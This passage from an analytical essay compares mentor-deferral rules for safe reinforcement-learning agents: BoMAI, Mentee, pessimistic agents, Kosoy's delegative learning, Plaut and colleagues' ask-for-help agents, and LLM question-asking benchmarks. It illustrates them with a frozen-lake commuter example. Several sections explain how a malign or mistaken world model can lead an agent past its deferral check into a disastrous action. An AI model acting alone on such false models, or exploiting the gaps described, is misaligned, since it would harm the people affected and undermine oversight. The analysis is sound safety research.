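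BoMAI needs only one calculation per episode, because the episode fixes when the mentor starts and stops. Mentee has no such boundaries, and it may need several steps with the mentor to learn anything. Suppose the mentor always drives to a village on the first step and to the bridge beyond it on the second. Mentee knows her route but gives equal weight to two models, one with the bridge open and one with it closed, and it expects too little reward from the route to try it alone. It would learn nothing from one step with her, but two steps would show whether the bridge is open, an information gain of about 0.69 nats.

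If Mentee considered only one-step bursts, it would never defer at home. Because it also considers longer ones, it has about a 4 per cent chance of deferring on the first step (with η at 1). If it does, it is then one step from the bridge, and the chance of deferring again rises to about 43 per cent. The mentor therefore has about a 1.7 per cent chance of reaching the bridge on the first attempt. BoMAI, with two-step episodes, would draw once for the whole episode and have a 69 per cent chance of sending her there.

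Mentee counts the information gains from recent timesteps so that the mentor always has some chance of finishing a burst of exploration. Inq's ability to continue old expeditions serves the same purpose for its own exploration.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring falls to zero and its value falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin only finitely many times. The value result requires a bounded horizon, which ordinary discounting provides. Both proofs assume prior support, and the reasoning is much the same as for BoMAI.

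Mentee may be slow to stop asking for help. For BoMAI, the squares of the probabilities of calling the mentor have a finite expected sum. For Mentee, the proof bounds only the sum of the sixth powers of a five-step burst's contribution to the probability of deferring. This bound would allow the contribution to shrink in proportion to t^(−1/5), in which case t must grow 100,000-fold for the contribution to fall to a tenth of its value.

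Cohen and colleagues also calculate the expected information gain for a simple gamble whose chance of paying out could be anything from 0 to 1. The gain falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials. It is about 0.19 before the first trial and still about 0.005 after a hundred evenly split results.

### Traps on a grid

In the grid-world with traps described earlier, each square had a 0.2 chance of containing a reward dispenser and a 0.2 chance of containing a trap. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The experiment compared Mentee with Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent. Every agent used the same approximate planner, which searched six steps ahead, and the same prior over what each square contained.

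The mentor was a program that avoided every trap and otherwise moved at random, so it was completely safe but bad at earning reward. Mentee modelled the mentor as picking at random from some set of directions on each square. There are 15 such sets per square, which makes 15^100 policies for the whole grid, and Mentee gave them all equal weight. The mentor's true policy was one of them, so the setup guaranteed this part of prior support.

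Cohen and colleagues set η to 0.1 and also tried values from 0.01 to 10,000. Several random seeds gave similar results. Mentee outperformed its three rivals and its mentor, and it deferred in 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of timesteps. The rivals fell into traps, which isn't surprising because an agent that enters ten unfamiliar squares on such a grid has only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every trap.

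The paper plots the scores as curves and doesn't count deaths, but comparing Mentee's scores with the mentor's shows that any deaths must have been few or late. The mentor never entered a trap, so its average reward can't have been negative, assuming that only traps gave negative rewards. No agent can average more than 0.75 outside a trap. If one of Mentee's 20 runs had ended in a trap, at −30 per timestep, before its halfway point, Mentee's average across all runs would have been below zero, and so below the mentor's.

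We can't tell from this result how much of the safety came from the mentor, because Mentee's prior already gave it a strong reason to avoid untested squares. Without a mentor, a good planner would probably have stayed safely near the start and earned no reward. The mentor led Mentee across safe squares until it reached a dispenser. Cohen and colleagues didn't test Mentee without a mentor, or with a prior that treated unknown squares as harmless. Either test would have helped separate the mentor's effect from the prior's.

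Like BoMAI, Mentee didn't treat the mentor's choices as evidence about the world. It could learn that the mentor never turned left on a certain square without raising its estimate of the danger to the left. Some of the deferral may also have been wasted on learning which way a random walker turns. The first move Mentee sees the mentor make from a new square gives about 1.04 bits of information about the mentor's habits. Under the published formula, with bursts of up to six steps, this alone could make Mentee defer up to about 9 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ground.

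The comparison with the rivals favors Mentee, since only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. The experiment is still fair evidence that an agent can surpass a weak but safe mentor while calling on it in fewer than one timestep in ten. It didn't include a mentor that made mistakes.

It also did not test whether poor generalization could destroy the agent while it exploits. Mentee's prior treated every square separately, so crossing fifty safe squares didn't make the next one look any safer. An agent in a larger world has to generalize from what it has seen. After crossing fifty frozen puddles with its mentor, it could wrongly infer that a frozen lake is safe too and drive onto it alone.

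## Would another rule for deferring prevent the first disaster?

A commuter may obey BoMAI's rule for when to call the mentor and still drive onto the lake alone, because the rule doesn't account for how dangerous the commuter's own next move is.

One version of the lake example will serve to compare BoMAI's rule with others. The main road earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In the true model, the lake has a 0.1 chance of earning 1 and a 0.9 chance of drowning the commuter, after which every reward is 0. In the false model, the ice always holds and the commuter is always on time. The false model has a weight of 0.8 and the true one 0.2. BoMAI and Mentee would both drive onto the ice on the first morning without calling the mentor. (The worked examples in this section are again illustrations based on the published definitions.)

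### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans with a group of world models instead of relying on the most probable one. It adds models to the group in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share, β. It then scores each plan by the worst result that any model in the group predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

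With β at 0.95, the group contains both models of the lake. If each day's reward counts for nine tenths as much as the previous day's, no plan that begins on the ice is worth more than 0.055 under the true model. The main road is worth 0.5 under both models, so the commuter stays on it. With β at 0.75, the group contains only the false model, so the commuter drives onto the lake.

The pessimistic agent avoids the ice here without asking anyone. It does have a rule for deferring, which works as follows:

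1. The agent draws one world model and one possible mentor policy at random, according to their weights.
2. It works out what the mentor would earn if both were correct.
3. It defers if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin.
4. It also defers whenever that worst-case value is 0.

The last condition comes closest to testing whether the agent's next action could be ruinous. It applies when every plan the agent can think of might earn nothing from then on.

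### A guarantee that starts on the first day

BoMAI's theorems describe the long run, but the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent covers its whole life. Take any event E that a program could recognize within set limits on time and memory. The chance that the agent ever causes E when it has never happened before is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The denominator as a whole is the prior weight of a doomsday model, which agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is this model's weight as a fraction of the truth's.

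The doomsday model makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so no evidence can count against it before then. If β is high enough, the doomsday model therefore stays in the group of models the agent consults. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or defers. A malign model that predicts accurately at first and falsely later survives for the same reason, but the doomsday model's untested prediction protects people.

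The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. One consequence is that, as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action its mentor would never take, provided a program can identify those actions within the same limits. A sufficiently pessimistic commuter whose mentor never drives on ice would almost certainly never drive on ice either.

With β very close to 1, the agent also considers doomsday models about the main road, so it may start by deferring to the mentor every morning. Each uneventful drive by the mentor sets a precedent that refutes some of these models. The remaining models are more contrived, such as one in which the road is deadly only on the third Tuesday in March, and they eventually have too little weight to matter.

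The theorem makes an exception for actions the mentor selects, so the agent could still hand over to her at a bad moment.

### What pessimism costs

The designers have to choose β without knowing the weight of the doomsday model. Cohen and Hutter point out that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because evidence from a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the true model's weight. But this wouldn't raise c_E, which stays the same until E happens. If describing E takes 100 extra bits, c_E is roughly 2^−100. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires β to be within about 8 × 10^−33 of 1, even if the true model's weight is close to 1.

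Pessimism also slows the correction of beliefs that are too gloomy. In the earlier case, BoMAI underrates text A, which the mentor always prints, and calls her with probability 0.25. In the same position, a pessimistic agent that plans one step ahead, with β at 0.95 and a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, defers with probability only 0.04. BoMAI switches to A after one success, but the pessimistic agent needs two more successes than failures before it drops the false model from its group.

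With probability 1, the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on how long either takes. Their agent is also intractable unless its set of world models is very simple.

The pessimistic agent can still improve on the mentor by changing how often it takes the actions she takes. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But strong pessimism keeps it from trying anything she never does, such as taking an underrated back road.

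### When the lie is about the safe option

Planning for the worst case protects the agent from models that overestimate rewards, but a model that underestimates the reward of a safe action can still push the agent towards a harmful one. The earlier malign model has a weight of 0.6 on the day it predicts a reward of 0 for the mentor's text A and 1 for the disastrous text B. A's true reward is still 0.5, but in this example B's is 0.01 instead of 0.

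The worst case for A is now 0 and the worst case for B is 0.01, so the pessimistic agent prefers B. It defers to the mentor only about 10 per cent of the time when it plans one step ahead with the same β and margin as before. BoMAI would defer about 67 per cent of the time.

If the malign model's predictions were false only for B, the result would be reversed. The pessimistic agent would print A, and BoMAI would print B without ever calling the mentor. Neither rule is better against every false prediction, at least with β at 0.95.

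A higher β fixes this because the agent then also consults a doomsday model in which B leads to a reward of 0 forever. Every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent is certain to defer. Its protection therefore depends on consulting models of even very improbable disasters, as well as on being cautious about the two leading models.

### Taking only the actions an advisor might take

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent decides whether to ask for help by checking whether its next action is safe. Each of its hypotheses describes both the world and the human advisor. From time to time, the agent draws one hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If one doesn't, the agent delegates the choice to her.

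This check works because Kosoy assumes a "sane" advisor, who never enters a trap and who takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe.

In this example, the two hypotheses about the lake have equal weight, as in Kosoy's theorem. In the true hypothesis, the lake is deadly and the advisor never drives on it. In the false one, the lake is the best route, so a sane advisor must sometimes take it, say one day in ten. If the agent samples the false hypothesis, its preferred action is to drive across the lake. But the advisor would never do that under the true hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

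She takes the main road, which had a probability of 1 under the true hypothesis and 0.9 under the false one, so the odds on the false hypothesis fall by a tenth. The agent discards hypotheses whose weight drops below a threshold. If the threshold is 5 per cent, 28 delegated drives are enough to eliminate the false hypothesis without anyone driving on the ice.

For Kosoy's agent, unlike BoMAI, the advisor's avoidance of the lake is evidence about the ice.

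Kosoy's proof still uses information, although the rule for deferring does not. Kosoy shows that each delegation is expected to reveal at least a certain amount of information. With N equally weighted hypotheses, there are only ln N nats to learn, which limits the expected number of delegations, much as in BoMAI's proof.

### How far to trust the advisor

Kosoy bounds regret, which includes the full loss from an early disaster. Each step's reward has γ times the weight of the previous step's. As γ approaches 1, the agent plans further ahead, and the bound on the share of reward it loses shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, that bound falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations grows about tenfold.

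The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, roughly as N^(3/2). With a million hypotheses, it would be uninformative unless the agent planned more than 10^36 steps ahead, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were only 1. The designers must also fix the agent's settings in advance for a particular γ.

The assumption that the advisor is sane, and so never enters traps, is the more serious weakness. If she once drives onto the lake by mistake and happens to get across, the agent rules out every hypothesis in which the ice is deadly. It would then consider the lake safe and might drive onto it alone.

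A timid advisor does less damage. If the lake were really the best route and she never took it, the agent would wrongly conclude that the main road was better, and it would lose reward but survive. Designers who can't find an advisor with exactly the right habits should therefore prefer one who is too cautious, though they would have to give up Kosoy's regret bound.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

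Both of these agents reason about a list of possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted a rule that didn't need Bayesian beliefs. They began by proving that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of timesteps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would certainly have avoided one.

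Imagine a town with 10,000 junctions, each with two turnings. One turning is safe, and the other carries a risk of death of at most 1 in 20,000, averaging 1 in 40,000. No junction gives any clue about another. A driver who makes a million turns and asks 1,000 questions will have to guess at 9,000 or more junctions, and will take the risky turning about 450,000 times. The chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. Timing the questions better would not help, because each answer covers only one junction.

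The agent therefore needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies an action the mentor took in a similar situation, it adds little risk compared with what she would do in the current one. The added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant that limits how quickly danger can change with distance.

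Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. At each timestep, their agent does the following:

1. It predicts which action the mentor would take.
2. It searches its stored examples for the most similar situation in which she took that action.
3. If even the closest example is too far away, it asks her and does what she would do.
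4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.

It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its predictions.

This agent never uses the rewards it receives, so the prospect of a high reward cannot lead it onto the lake. If "drive onto the ice" is an action that the mentor has never taken, the agent has no example of it and must ask first. But if the action is "drive straight ahead", the mentor has taken it thousands of times, and a snow-covered lake may look like a snow-covered road. Whether the agent asks first then depends on whether its measure of distance puts the two far apart.

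Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would violate the assumption. They reply that a better representation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. That is true, but such a representation must already reflect where the danger begins. They also acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

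### Few mistakes, each of them small

The guarantee limits both the number of mistakes and how bad each one can be. Suppose a single number, such as the thickness of the ice, describes a situation, and the agent will act for a million timesteps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it will wrongly predict the mentor's action about 32 times without asking. The familiarity threshold is a distance of 0.001, so each mistake adds at most L/1,000 to the risk, and together they add at most about 0.03 L.

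An agent with a longer planned lifetime makes more mistakes, but its designers also set a stricter threshold, which shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. The bound on the total added risk therefore falls towards zero as the planned lifetime increases. This is a stronger result than a falling average risk, which would still allow a fatal crash.

The price rises steeply with the number of measurements needed to describe a situation.

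| Measurements per situation | Questions in a million timesteps | Increase in lifetime needed to halve the bound on added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4 million times |
| 100 | 934,000 | about 6 × 10^60 times |

These figures also ignore constants and logarithms, but they show why Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many measurements. With 100 measurements, the mentor would make nearly every decision for the first million timesteps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent earlier examples could greatly reduce how many questions it asks.

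Plaut and colleagues' reward theorem compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then follows her own route. If she reaches the office every day and the agent's car sinks on the first day, all the rewards the agent loses count toward its shortfall. The total shortfall still grows more slowly than the agent's lifetime. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian agents, whose reward guarantees don't count such losses.

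The theorem allows infinitely many possible situations, whereas Kosoy's assumes a finite number. But the theorem requires the agent to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's, and to observe everything relevant about its situation.

An agent that ignores reward also cannot discover that it could do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent would keep predicting the coin toss, whereas Cohen and Hutter's learns to prefer heads to tails, and Kosoy's can settle on an advisor's best action even if she rarely takes it.

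### Can a learned model estimate what it would gain by asking?

Designers of practical systems can't compute BoMAI's expected information gain, but they could approximate it by training several neural networks to predict the results of the mentor's actions and having the agent defer to her when the predictions differ.

This would detect some kinds of uncertainty, but not a mistake that all the networks share. If they all learned from summer driving, they might all predict that the lake is flat, open ground. They would hardly disagree, and planning for the worst of their predictions wouldn't help either, because none of them would predict a disaster. A check for unfamiliar situations might still stop the car if it detected that ice was new.

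An earlier practical system, described in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), asks for help after the agent has entered an irreversible state. The agents trained in simulated control tasks and didn't know in advance which states were irreversible. The algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and it needed less experience and fewer human interventions than existing methods. In the typical case, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and a person can put it back. At the lake, a call for help after the car has gone through the ice would come too late to prevent the disaster.

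Language models can ask people questions in words, which would make a big difference in the lake example. If BoMAI could ask its mentor whether the ice would hold, and trusted her answer, the expected information gain would be about 0.50 nats, which is all the uncertainty it has.

Information gain is much harder to calculate for a real conversation. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that it can't be computed directly in open-ended domains, because nobody can define all the possible states of the user (such as every possible medical condition) and their probabilities. Its method, Learn-to-Ask, instead takes records of human experts' conversations, works out in hindsight what information each expert was seeking, and trains a language model to ask for the same information.

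This assumes that experience has taught the experts to ask highly informative questions. Even if it has, their questions reflect gaps in their own knowledge, and the model's gaps may be different. A local driver who knows the ice is thin never asks about it, so a model trained on her questions might not ask either.

In *Value of Information* (2026), a language model decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would improve its expected results and comparing this with the time and effort the user would spend answering. The framework accounts for how ambiguous the request is, how much is at stake and how much mental effort the question demands.

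This is a better trigger than information gain when mistakes differ in severity. Suppose the commuter is 99.9 per cent sure that the ice will hold. The expected information gain from asking is about 0.008 nats, however bad it is to fall through. If drowning only means a reward of 0 for the day, the answer is worth about 0.0004 in expected reward. If drowning takes away 100 units of reward, the answer is worth about 0.09, over 200 times as much, and the commuter has a good reason to ask.

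But the commuter takes the probabilities in both calculations from their own beliefs. If they were certain the ice was safe, they would see no value in asking, however terrible drowning was. Counting the stakes helps with a belief that is probably false, but not with one that leaves no room for doubt.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether an agent asks for the facts its decision depends on. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. Someone else holds the missing facts and answers only questions about specific objects. A solver has labelled each fact with its regret, to separate facts that matter from those that don't. A judge scores the agent's plan against the true conditions, and the agent may revise a rejected plan up to twice.

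The design also compares the agent's results with its results under complete information. This helps distinguish failing to ask from failing to plan well with the facts.

Ask2Decide deals with uncertainty about facts the agent lacks, whereas an agent with a misleading model already has a wrong answer. A closer test of the lake problem would give the agent a convincing but false report that the ice was safe, along with access to someone who knew it wasn't. It would count only the first plan, because a driver who followed a bad plan could fall through the ice before the agent had a chance to revise it.
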